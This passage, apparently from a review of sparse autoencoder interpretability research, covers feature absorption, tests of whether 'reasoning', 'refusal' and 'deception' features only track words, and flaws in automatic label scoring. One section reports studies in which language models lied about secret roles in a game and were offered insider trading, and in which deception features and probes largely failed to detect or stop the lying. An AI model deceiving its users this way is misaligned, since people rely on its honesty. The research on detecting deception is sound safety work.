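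4. Count a case of absorption if the feature with the largest effect beats the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025.
5. Divide the number of cases by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly.

The team chose the thresholds by inspecting the data but reports that a range of values would work similarly. In the fourth step, for instance, any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 should work, because a typical absorbing feature had an effect above 6 while all the others were well below 0.5.

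The measured absorption rate is probably an underestimate because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where two or more features share the absorbed direction. The method also can't measure absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By about layer 18, the model has moved the information about the letter to the position where it will write the answer, so ablating features on the original token has little effect. Absorption may well continue in later layers.

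Within these limits, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features and SAEs they trained themselves for the early layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. At the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, they reported results from hundreds of SAEs and concluded that changing an SAE's size or number of active features would not solve the problem. Rates varied widely by letter, so a result for S may not hold for T.

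Later versions of the measure replace the ablation with a simpler calculation, which makes them faster and usable in every layer. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts full absorption when the main features are inactive and one other feature supplies at least 40% of the probe's direction. Without the ablation, however, the measure no longer shows whether the model uses what the other feature supplies.

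*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives a simple example of the absorption score in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. If the main feature for S misses three out of ten S-tokens and other features cover all three, the score is 30%. A low score is reassuring only if precision is also high, so the paper goes too far in saying that a low score means the general feature is reliable. A feature that fired on every token would have no absorption because it would never miss an S-token, but "starts with S" would be a bad label for it. *Tree SAE* (2026) partly addresses this problem by requiring a feature to reach an F1 above 0.4 before it counts as a first-letter feature.

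Absorption is usually tested with first letters, but it also affects features that track meaning. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. Someone relying on the larger SAE might think the model didn't treat Lily as a female name.

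"Absorption" doesn't mean the same thing in every paper. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for cases in which "apple", "banana" and "pear" lose their separate features and a shared "fruit" direction represents all three. That is almost the reverse of what happened to "short", because in *HiPACE*'s cases the general feature survives and the specific ones disappear.

They calculate when this saves an SAE more than it costs. Suppose k members of a family are present at once, each active feature costs λ, and α is the size of the part that each member doesn't share with the others. Separate features cost λk and leave no error. A single shared feature costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The shared feature is cheaper when:

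λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 when two members are present and about 0.28 when ten are. Zhang and colleagues compared this prediction with SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small language model, using families of nouns from the dictionary database WordNet. The directions in the SAEs followed the predicted order, with correlations of −0.605 in layer 6 and −0.914 in layer 11 on families held out for the final test. These results are about the directions of features and don't show how often a feature labelled "fruit" fails to fire on "apple".

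### How far do newer SAEs reduce absorption?

One proposed remedy is to make the SAE use the same weights for its encoder and decoder. By the calculation above, the general feature needs an encoder direction of a − b but a decoder direction of a to leave out "short", and shared weights make that impossible. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that sharing the weights removed absorption on the artificial data, even when the true directions overlapped, though in that case the copy was no longer perfect.

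*Broken Latents* reports that the remedy worked less well on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, where SAEs with shared weights still seemed to show absorption or something similar. Further experiments with artificial data suggest a reason. Sharing the weights worked when the SAE had more features than there were true directions, but failed when it had fewer, and real language models may well represent more concepts than an SAE has features. In the failed cases, the histogram of a feature's activations had several peaks, which could be a useful warning sign if the pattern also holds for real models.

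Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, have had more success. Bussmann and colleagues arrange the features in order and require the first few to copy the model's activity on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full set. Training minimizes the sum of the errors at all these sizes:

Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

Here x̂_m is the copy made with only the first m features. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 1,000 features and "short" comes later. In the copy made with only the first 1,000, the feature for "short" can't supply the S direction. If the general feature doesn't fire on "short" either, that copy loses the direction and its error rises, so training penalizes the gap. This presumably doesn't protect against gaps between two features that always enter the copy together, since no copy includes one without the other.

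On artificial data with a hierarchy, the Matryoshka SAE's general features kept firing when the specific ones did, but an ordinary SAE's did not. On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active features per token, Matryoshka SAEs had much lower absorption rates than the other designs. Zhang and colleagues report that SAEBench also found them the strongest design at moderate numbers of active features.

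Matryoshka SAEs copy the model's activity less accurately, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Bussmann and colleagues consider the loss minor and worth accepting. *C²R*, which trains an SAE to use its features more consistently across different texts, reports the lowest absorption among methods that copy the activity accurately. It leaves Matryoshka SAEs out of that comparison because their copies aren't accurate enough. Someone who wants to find every text that involves a concept should probably accept a worse copy in exchange for fewer gaps. Accuracy matters more when the SAE's copy replaces the model's activity in order to trace a computation.

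Less absorption doesn't guarantee better labels either. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes a core of useful features from trained Matryoshka SAEs and builds new SAEs around it. On Gemma 2 2B, the new SAEs had as little absorption as the originals or less. But their scores for automatic labelling dropped sharply when they had the fewest active features per token.

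## Are features labelled with abstract concepts responding to particular words?

A program can check whether a token starts with S, but not whether a passage contains reasoning, a refusal or a lie. Researchers usually look for features for such behaviour by comparing texts that show it with texts that don't. These texts also differ in wording, so a feature that responds to "wait" can easily be mistaken for one that responds to reasoning. Researchers have tested reasoning features most thoroughly. Many do respond to a few words, but the tests were too strict to show that none responds to anything more.

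### The case for reasoning features

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) looked for the features behind this behaviour in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model. They started by choosing ten expressions typical of DeepSeek-R1's traces, which they found by comparing the traces with ordinary worked solutions to the same problems: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another".

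Preventing the model from writing these words lowered its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 20.0%. Banning the same number of random words lowered it only to 48.6% on average.

The team then gave each of the 65,536 features in an SAE for layer 19 a ReasonScore. This is roughly the feature's share of all activation near the ten expressions (from two tokens before to three tokens after), minus its share elsewhere. The score also favours features that respond to many of the ten expressions over those that respond to one or two. The team read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

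The selection method could not have picked a feature that tracked reasoning without firing near these words. The argument that the 46 features track more than words therefore depends on two other experiments.

In the first, the team steered the model with ten of the features. Six raised accuracy on all three benchmarks, which covered mathematics and science. The largest gain was on AIME, where feature 61104 raised the score from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems out of 30. Feature 16778 made the traces up to 20.5% longer. When the team asked how many r's are in "strawberry", the unsteered model gave a short correct answer. The steered model gave the same answer after spelling the word out repeatedly, with "wait" and "let me" throughout.

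The gains are less impressive than they look. Nine of the ten features were the top performers among the 46 on MATH-500, one of the three benchmarks, so their later results on it probably benefited from luck. The team compared steered runs with unsteered ones, but not with runs steered by random features. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the gains, because feature 61104 produced the largest gain while making the reasoning traces slightly shorter on all three benchmarks.

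The second experiment is harder to explain if the features only detect words. None of the 46 features had a close match in an SAE for the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, which had no reasoning training. Training the SAE further on reasoning traces, still with the base model, produced matches for 4% of them. Training it with both the traces and the reasoning model produced matches for 51–60%. The base model processed the same words in those traces, so a plain detector for "wait" should have appeared in its SAE too.

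The features therefore seem to depend on something that reasoning training changed. That could still be how the model uses the words themselves. A reasoning model often checks its work after writing "wait", so its internal activity at that word may differ from the base model's. The experiment doesn't show whether the features would respond when a model checks its work without writing such a word.

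### Adding a few words to ordinary text

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested the words directly. They took reasoning texts from two collections, one of difficult mathematics problems and one of general questions, and ordinary texts from the Pile. They cut every text to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation on it. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, which measures how far apart two averages are compared with the spread of the data:

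d = (ā_R − ā_N) / s

Here ā_R and ā_N are the feature's average activations on reasoning and non-reasoning texts, and s is their pooled standard deviation:

s = √{ [(n_R − 1)s_R² + (n_N − 1)s_N²] / (n_R + n_N − 2) }

Each n is the number of texts in a group, and each s on the right is that group's standard deviation. The 100 features with the highest d became the candidates. Their average d was between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, layer and collection, so they distinguished the two kinds of text.

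For each candidate, the team found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most in the reasoning texts. They added these to ordinary texts in eight ways, such as putting three of the top tokens at the start, replacing random words with them, or inserting one three-token phrase. They calculated d again, this time between 500 texts with the added words and 500 without, and classified each feature by the method that had the largest effect. These are the results for the 14 main configurations, which covered three models:

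| d after adding words | Ma and colleagues' category | Average share of candidates | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | token-driven | 44% | 23–66% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | partially token-driven | 12% | 6–16% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | weakly token-driven | 18% | 14–25% |
| below 0.2, or not significant | context-dependent | 26% | 10–55% |

The paper's headline result, that 45–90% of candidates responded to added words, combines the first three categories. The weakest effects in that group are very small. If activations followed a bell curve, then at a d of 0.2 a text with the added words would activate the feature more than a text without them about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the words had no effect. At a d of 0.8, it would do so about 71% of the time. Chance is unlikely to explain even the weak effects, because it would rarely produce a d of 0.2 with 500 texts in each group. But a feature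 that responds this weakly to the added words may well respond mainly to something else.

The results also depend on the model. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, only 1–8% of candidates were token-driven, and about half were context-dependent. The headline range excludes these models and two checks that ranked the features by other measures. With all 22 configurations included, the range would be 43–96%.

Adding words often raised a feature's activation only part of the way to its level on reasoning text. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the candidates' median activation rose from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. Their average rose from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on mathematical reasoning, but a few very active features dominate that average. This configuration had the largest share of context-dependent candidates among the 14 main ones, so the typical feature may have come closer to its reasoning-text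 level in some of the others.

The experiment also needed a control with random words. Adding any three tokens disturbs a text, and comparing the result with unaltered text doesn't separate that disturbance from the effect of the chosen words. Random words probably wouldn't produce effects as large as 0.8, but they might account for some of the weak ones.

The strongest evidence against the label "reasoning" may be how few candidate features the same study found with both of its text collections. In the Gemma 3 models, the team compared the 100 candidates from the mathematics texts with the 100 from the general questions for the same SAE, and only 11 to 32 features were in both lists. A general reasoning feature should separate both kinds of reasoning from ordinary text, so most candidates seem to respond to something specific to one collection, such as its subject or style.

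*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) reran the experiment with the released code and got almost the same results. Of 100 features, 46 were token-driven in both runs, and 21 were context-dependent in the rerun, compared with 23 in the original. This makes a mistake in the reported numbers unlikely, but it doesn't address objections to the design.

Ma and colleagues used the same SAE as Galichin and colleagues but chose their own candidate features instead of testing the 46 that Galichin and colleagues had selected. Of Ma and colleagues' candidates, 46% were token-driven with the mathematics texts and 25% with the general questions.

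### Counterexamples for the remaining features

The context-dependent features might respond to reasoning, or to a pattern too long for three tokens to reproduce. Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the 364, taking up to 20 from each configuration. They counted a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it fired reliably on reasoning, did not fire on other text that merely sounds like reasoning, and still fired when the same reasoning was reworded.

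The language model Gemini 3 Pro tried to find counterexamples:

1. It read the feature's top tokens and some reasoning texts that strongly activated it, and guessed what pattern the feature detects.
2. It wrote texts that had this pattern but no reasoning. A text counted as a false positive if it activated the feature to more than half its maximum on reasoning texts.
3. It rewrote the feature's top reasoning texts in other words while trying to preserve their meaning. A rewrite counted as a false negative if the activation was below 5% of that maximum.
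4. It repeated this for up to ten rounds, stopping early once it had three valid counterexamples of each kind.
5. It gave a verdict based on all the evidence.

Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine. It classified 236 of them as confounded with high confidence. The result was the same for a further 117 features from Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma 2 models.

Some of the counterexamples are convincing. Feature 163 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B fired on texts that planned an explanation, but also on directions for tourists, who "first need to traverse" a jungle path to reach a temple. Gemini concluded that the feature detects sentences of the form "To do X, first you need to do Y", which is a pattern of wording more complex than a single word.

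Some apparent false positives depend on what counts as reasoning. Feature 13118 fired on a text in which someone works out how to pack fragile china, wrapping the plates separately and then cushioning the cups. Gemini classified this as a false positive, but many people would call planning a form of reasoning. "Planning a task in separate steps" might be a fair label for the feature, even if "reasoning" is too broad.

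The rewrites have the opposite problem, because some removed the reasoning along with the wording. In one of the texts that activated feature 1123, the writer thinks through recent advances in AI research. The rewrite only reports that generative AI is advancing rapidly, so even a feature for reasoning should not activate on it. A problem about stickers is a better test, because the rewrite still subtracts 4 from 7 but drops the first-person narration. The feature does not activate on that rewrite.

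Ma and colleagues report no run of this test on a feature whose meaning other evidence already supports, such as one that fires for the same landmark in several languages. We therefore don't know how often a good feature would pass. Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample, needed only three successes, and also gave the final verdict. If well-supported features also failed, the score of zero out of 248 would reflect the test more than the reasoning features.

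### Why an SAE might keep the word and lose the reasoning

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features that respond to particular words. They suppose that the model's activity on a reasoning text has two parts: a cue, such as "wait", with strength a along a single direction, and the varied content of the reasoning, with overall strength b spread randomly over n other directions. They assume that the SAE has a feature for every direction, so only the sparsity penalty prevents it from copying both parts.

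With a penalty of weight λ, the best choice is to reduce every activation by λ/2 and set any that are smaller than this to zero. The cue is one large activation, so it loses little. The content consists of many small ones, typically about b/√n each, and most of them disappear. The theorem says that the expected squared size of the content that survives is at most:

b² √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

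If a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.5, the cue keeps 0.75 of its strength, while the content keeps at most 29% of its squared size when spread over 25 directions and at most 1.4% when spread over 100. Unlike absorption, this loss doesn't require one feature to take over another's role. A similar theorem covers TopK SAEs, which can keep the cue but not many small activations.

The theorem depends on the assumption that the content has no stable direction of its own. The cue doesn't have to be a word. If a model used one direction for "checking an earlier step", however it phrased the check, the SAE would keep that direction for the same reason it keeps the one for "wait". The theorem covers the case where a model represents reasoning diffusely, but whether models do is an empirical question. Ma and colleagues describe their mathematical model as simplified and use it only to motivate their experiments.

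### Can steering settle the question?

Steering with a feature that only detects a word may still change how a model reasons, because words themselves can change a model's behaviour. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) gave a base model short openings for its replies. Starting with "I'm sorry" made the model refuse both harmful requests and harmless ones, such as how to stop a Python process. Starting with "Okay" in a new paragraph made its refusals more selective, like those of versions trained to follow instructions or to reason, and made its text more similar to reasoning traces.

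A feature that only promotes "wait" could therefore lead to more checking, and even to better answers. Galichin and colleagues found that banning reasoning words greatly reduced accuracy, which fits this explanation. Their steering results are good evidence that the features affect reasoning, but they don't show whether the features do so through words or in some other way. One could test this by steering with the features while banning the ten expressions. If the gains remained, the features must do more than promote those expressions.

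Ma and colleagues ran a small steering experiment on three features in Gemma 3 12B. They report minimal changes or lower accuracy, and some of the drops were large. Steering one feature lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. Steering another lowered accuracy on AIME from 26.7% to 10.0%.

Drops like these could mean the steering was so strong that it damaged the model's output generally. Both teams steered at twice the feature's maximum activation, but Galichin and colleagues chose that strength after trials on their own model. Ronge and colleagues found that steering is sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context, so a failure at one setting is weak evidence about what a feature represents. The two steering experiments also used different models and features, and they don't contradict each other.

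### Could the reasoning be spread over many features?

Ma and colleagues say that their results don't rule out features that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning. For example, a feature might fire on "wait" only when the model is about to correct itself. It would fail the test with rewritten texts because they no longer contain "wait", and researchers might mistake it for a word detector, even though "wait, before a correction" would be a useful label. A fairer test would compare the feature's activation on "wait" in a corrected calculation with its activation on "wait" in "wait for the bus".

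They also leave open the possibility that a model represents reasoning with many features at once, so that no single feature deserves the label. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) studied groups of features by ablating all those active when a model answered a multiple-choice question and measuring how much the answer changed. Some of these features might stand only for the answer letter, so the study repeated the test without ablating the features that fire on A, B, C or D alone. It concluded that the effect came from features related to reasoning. But this control excludes only features for the letters, so features for "therefore" or for the topic of the question could still have contributed.

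*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) takes another approach and proposes SAEs that work on chunks of text instead of single tokens. This makes sense for reasoning, since correcting a mistake takes a sentence or more, while an ordinary SAE computes feature activations separately for each token. A chunk can still contain a cue word, so these SAEs' features would need the same tests.

### Refusal

The search for refusal features has a similar weakness. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used one example conversation, in which a user asks how to hack into a computer system and the assistant replies, "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with hacking into computer systems." It took as candidates the features that fired most often and most strongly on the reply. This would select a feature for declining a request, but also one for apologies or for the word "cannot".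 Testing the candidates on ordinary apologies, and on refusals without an apology, could distinguish these features.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) started from a direction linked to refusal in Qwen3-1.7B and searched an SAE's 32,768 features in three ways: encoding the direction with the SAE, comparing the direction with each feature's decoder direction, and comparing activations on refusals and wrong answers. The features it found included one for the usual opening of a refusal, one for "Sorry" and "Oops", one for formal official language and one for hedging.

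Each of these features reflects the style of a refusal, and none alone represents a decision not to help. Together they may still describe well how the model refuses. The opening words could even help cause the refusal, since "I'm sorry" was enough to make a base model refuse. But "refusal" would be a misleading label for the apology feature, which probably won't fire on a blunt "no" and may also fire when the model apologises for a mistake.

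The same study looked for features that were more active on wrong answers than on refusals. The top ones responded to attempts to answer and to formatting. They also fired on correct answers, so they would be poor detectors of false statements even though they separate wrong answers from refusals.

### Deception

Lying is a particularly hard case for labels based on example texts, because a lie need not contain any words about lying. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 38 language models play a game in which each had a secret role and was likely to lose if it admitted this. Every model lied at least once, although the team ran as few as two trials with some of them.

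The team then checked whether Gemma Scope features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" activated while a Gemma model lied. Most of them did not activate in most examples, and the only one that activated reliably had a label about secrecy in interactions. The labels may still correctly describe the texts that activate the features. There is no reason to expect a feature for text about betrayal to activate when a model falsely says "I am a Snail", because the sentence would look the same if it were true.

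Steering didn't stop the model from lying about its role either. In Llama 3.3 70B, the team tried more than 100 features found by a search for deception, turning them fully down and in some cases fully up. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them. This suggests that steering worked for topics but that the "deception" features did not control lying. DeLeeuw and colleagues call the findings preliminary. A model playing a game may also differ internally from one that deceives a user in earnest.

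*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports more promising features. It compared a model's activity under instructions to answer truthfully and to deceive, and selected the two features in each layer that differed most. The top features in layer 16 were active almost only under truthful instructions, and those in layer 32 mainly under deceptive ones. The paper reasonably calls them "deception-associated", but they may respond to the instruction rather than the lie. Testing them on lies the model was not instructed to tell would help to distinguish the two.

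An SAE could also contain information about deception without any single feature representing it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained probes to detect deception in Gemma 2 27B, some on the model's activations and others on its SAE features. On most datasets, the SAE probes did about as well as the activation probes or slightly worse. The features therefore preserve much of the information, at least when a probe can combine them, though a probe can also learn to rely on cues rather than deception itself.

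DeLeeuw and colleagues gave Llama models 149 prompts that offered a chance of insider trading. The overall pattern of feature activations, without any labels, separated replies that made the trade from refusals. But in the smaller model, the features that differed most between the two groups had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Quantity fields in structured data". A reply that places an order naturally contains more of both, so the pattern may show only that the model was trading.

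## Do automatic scores separate good labels from bad ones?

Searching for counterexamples takes many attempts per feature, and Neuronpedia has labels for tens of millions of features. Researchers therefore usually rely on automatic scores, which measure how well a language model can predict when a feature fires from its label. These scores are good at exposing labels unrelated to the feature but poor at exposing labels that are too broad. Some of the tests also contain clues that allow a high score without any label.

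### How the scores work

The oldest method is simulation, which OpenAI introduced in 2023 to score labels for neurons. A judge model reads the label and predicts the activation on every token in a set of texts. The score is the correlation between the predictions, â, and the real activations, a:

r = Σ (a_i − ā)(â_i − m) / √[ Σ (a_i − ā)² · Σ (â_i − m)² ]

The sums run over all tokens, and ā and m are the averages of the real and predicted activations. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

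Predicting a number for every token is expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimated that simulation for 100,000 features, with 100 texts each and Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, would cost between $3,600 and $18,700. They proposed cheaper tests. A feature is silent on almost every token, so the main thing to predict is whether it fires at all:

- Detection, which asks the judge about whole texts, would cost about $590 for the same 100,000 features.
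- Fuzzing, which asks about marked tokens, would cost about $680.
- Embedding uses no judge. A small model turns the label and the texts into vectors, and the score is the chance that the label is closer to a random activating text than to a random non-activating one. It would cost about $50.

Fuzzing and detection reveal different mistakes. A label that names the right token but omits the required context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection, especially if the token is common. Detection is easier in another way, because the judge doesn't have to know which token made the feature fire.

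Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted the texts that activated the features. The rank correlation between these ratings and the automatic scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for embedding. The first three scores are therefore useful evidence of whether a label fits, but far too weak to replace a person's judgement of a single label.

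### Why broad labels do well

A common way to combine a judge's answers is balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ × (share of activating texts accepted + share of other texts rejected)

Balanced accuracy averages the judge's accuracy on activating texts and its accuracy on other texts, which matters when the two groups differ in size. EleutherAI used 50 activating texts and 20 others for detection. A judge that always answered "yes" would be right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

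The first share measures the label's recall, to the extent that the judge applies the label correctly. The second share doesn't measure the label's precision, because precision depends on how often the label fits ordinary text where the feature is inactive, and a test may include very little such text.

EleutherAI's example is a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that 1% of random texts contain "stop", and that 60% of the feature's firings follow "don't". Suppose also that the judge applies short labels perfectly but misses 3% of the activating texts when the label is longer. Three possible labels would then get these scores:

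| Label | BA with random texts | BA with other texts that contain "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 0.985 | 0.985 |

With random texts, the broad label scores higher than the correct one. If the feature fires on only one "stop" in 20, the broad label's precision is 5%, but a random sample contains almost no texts where "stop" appears and the feature doesn't fire. The narrow label scores much lower because it fails on texts that are certain to be in the test. EleutherAI points out that simulation has the same bias, since a judge could predict firing on every "stop" and still get a high correlation.

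The obvious way to make automatic scores better at separating good labels from bad ones is to use harder counterexamples. EleutherAI tried using texts that activate features with similar directions, but considered the method unfinished because two similar features can fire on the same text. McCann's discrimination score is meant to serve the same purpose. It compares how well a label fits its own feature with how well it fits similar ones.

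Another test has a model write ten new texts that fit the label and counts how many activate the feature. When EleutherAI did this for 300 labels, a significant fraction of them produced no texts that activated the feature. Those labels may have left out necessary context, or the model may have written poor examples. This test has the opposite bias to detection because it doesn't penalize labels that are too narrow. If a feature activates on "stop" in both "don't stop" and "won't stop", the label "'stop' after 'don't'" could still get a perfect score.

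Fuzzing should be harder to pass with a broad label, because EleutherAI put its wrong marks on random tokens in texts that did activate the feature. But the judge, usually Llama 3 70B, was very bad at rejecting these marks. EleutherAI suspected the task was too hard for the model. Newer models may do better, but a fuzzing score from a weak judge may mainly show that the judge accepted the correct marks.

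### A rule that ignores the label

Neuronpedia stores the judge's answers with some of its fuzzing scores, so researchers can check what else could have produced those scores. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 stored runs for 500 randomly chosen features of a GPT-2 Small SAE. The judge was either Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B in all but one run.

Each run had 20 activating texts and 5 others. The site had cut the activating texts to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so in 91.3% of them the peak was on the ninth token, in the centre. The correct marks almost always included this token, while the marks on the other texts almost never did.

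Chen tested a rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked, without using the label or the words in the text. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

The number of marks also reveals which texts are activating. The software leaves weak activations unmarked in activating texts but includes them when calculating how many marks to put on the other texts. Activating texts had 1.9 marks on average and the others had 3.6. A rule based only on the number of marks scored 0.969.

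The centre rule's result depends on which tokens were marked, and Neuronpedia did not store this. Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code, but had to infer which version the site had used. If the marks on non-activating texts were in random places instead, the centre rule would score 0.880. This is expected, because 3.6 marks among 17 tokens would cover the centre about 21% of the time. The rule would then beat the judges on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. The rule based on the number of marks doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't use their positions.

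The judges showed little sign of using the centre clue. For the first 50 features in the SAE, Chen found 16 texts per judge on which the clue pointed to the wrong answer. The three judges were right on 14, 14 and 15 of them, so they rarely followed the clue. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks. They did better on features where the number of marks was a better clue, but these may also be features that fire on a few obvious tokens.

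Chen's study shows that a score of 0.838 on this test isn't evidence for a label by itself, because a rule can score higher without a label. It doesn't show that the labels are wrong or that the judges relied on clues in the texts, though a judge trained on such texts would probably learn those clues. When Chen trained a small model to predict activations on these texts, it scored 0.526 on new features with their labels and 0.438 without labels.

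In 27 newer runs for features of Gemma 2 2B, the texts were longer and the peak could be anywhere, so the centre rule scored only 0.552. The rule based on the number of marks scored 0.981, while the judges scored 0.794. The current version of Delphi always marks the same position in non-activating texts. Some of its test texts are also ones it used to write the label (10 out of 50 for every feature that Chen checked). This overlap favours Delphi's own labels over labels from people who never saw those texts, and might explain a little of why experts' labels scored so much lower in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study.

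Chen also found that OpenAI's original simulation data lists each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first. Predicting activity on every token of those five texts, and none elsewhere, gave an average correlation of 0.227 across 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations, which used the labels. GPT-4 could not have used the order of the texts because it didn't see it.

A rule that knows nothing about individual tokens can do this well because a simulation score combines two skills, recognizing which texts activate a feature and recognizing which tokens do so within a text. Chen separates them:

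r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within texts and r_b is the correlation between the texts' averages. η² is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A label that gives only the general subject of the texts can raise the second term but not the first.

### Do the clues change which label wins?

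A clue that raised every score equally would matter little when comparing two labels. Chen tested this on 49 features, using simulation with Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers. One set of texts came from Neuronpedia, and the other came from ordinary web pages, cut at random places so that the position of the peak was not a clue.

Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's texts to 0.331 on the new ones, although the two sets also differed in the length of the texts and in how many of them activated the feature. The features ranked in a similar order on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.732. Under a rule Chen had set in advance, this result did not show that the clues had distorted the ranking. But 49 features and one judge might not be enough to reveal a moderate distortion.

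Most of these features had two labels on Neuronpedia, so Chen also checked which label scored higher. The same label scored higher on both sets of texts for 36 of the 49 features, compared with about half expected by chance. But when Chen split a single set of texts in half, the two halves disagreed about which label was better for 25–31% of features. A test with so few texts can't reliably tell a feature's better label from its worse one, with or without clues.

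Removing the clues from fuzzing should be fairly easy if each non-activating text copies its marks from a random activating text. Chen proves that a rule based only on the marks can have a balanced accuracy of at most ½(1 + D), where D measures how much the marks on activating texts differ from those on other texts, from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns that never overlap. Copying the marks would make D equal 0, so no such rule could beat guessing on average. Chen derived this solution but did not test it.

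### Labels for a model that has learned nothing

The features themselves can also make a score look more impressive than it is. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs for trained Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with SAEs for copies of the models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE and then judged the labels.

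In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped. The researchers also ran a control in which each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, so words had no consistent representation, and scores were close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than they did in larger models. This fits earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, whose automatic scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

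A random model can still have features that are easy to label because it gives each word a consistent vector, and random layers don't erase the differences between words. An SAE can then learn a feature for a single word. The study measured how far a feature depended on single tokens with entropy:

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

Here p_t is token t's share of the feature's activation across its top examples. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random models it was generally lower and did not rise like this. Only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still had high-scoring labels.

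The researchers conclude that average scores don't measure how abstract the features are. They call entropy an indirect measure of abstractness. It is also a rough one, because a feature for tokens that start with S would have high entropy without being abstract. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

This objection to labels is weaker than it may seem. If a feature in a random model fires only on "papers", then "the word 'papers'" is an accurate label and should score highly, but that score is not evidence that the model has learned anything about papers.

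Some of the study's sample labels are wrong in a related way, because they describe a meaning when the feature detects a word. One feature in a random model is labelled "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something", but its top three examples are about Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Another feature fires on "trainers", whether the word means coaches, training equipment or shoes.

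A commenter in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that several interpretability researchers, including Adam Karvonen, considered the paper's results valid but partly a product of the automatic labelling pipeline. The commenter was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than the model. Neither point contradicts the paper, which itself criticises the pipeline's scores.

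Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made parts of the SAE random instead. In one version, each feature's decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. GPT-4o mini wrote and judged labels for 200 features of each SAE, using detection with 50 activating texts and 50 others. The restricted SAE averaged 0.88, and the ordinary one averaged 0.90.

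The SAE in that comparison could still learn a lot. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.8, 36% of a direction's squared length can come from training. The encoder had no such restriction, and it decides when a feature fires, which is all that detection tests.

The version with a random, fixed encoder is a better test of labels. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7, although training had adjusted only their firing thresholds and what they added to the model's activity. This fits Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that people often saw a pattern in the top sentences for random directions in BERT. A score above 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that training found a meaningful feature, but the random encoder clearly did worse than the trained one.

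### Repeating the test

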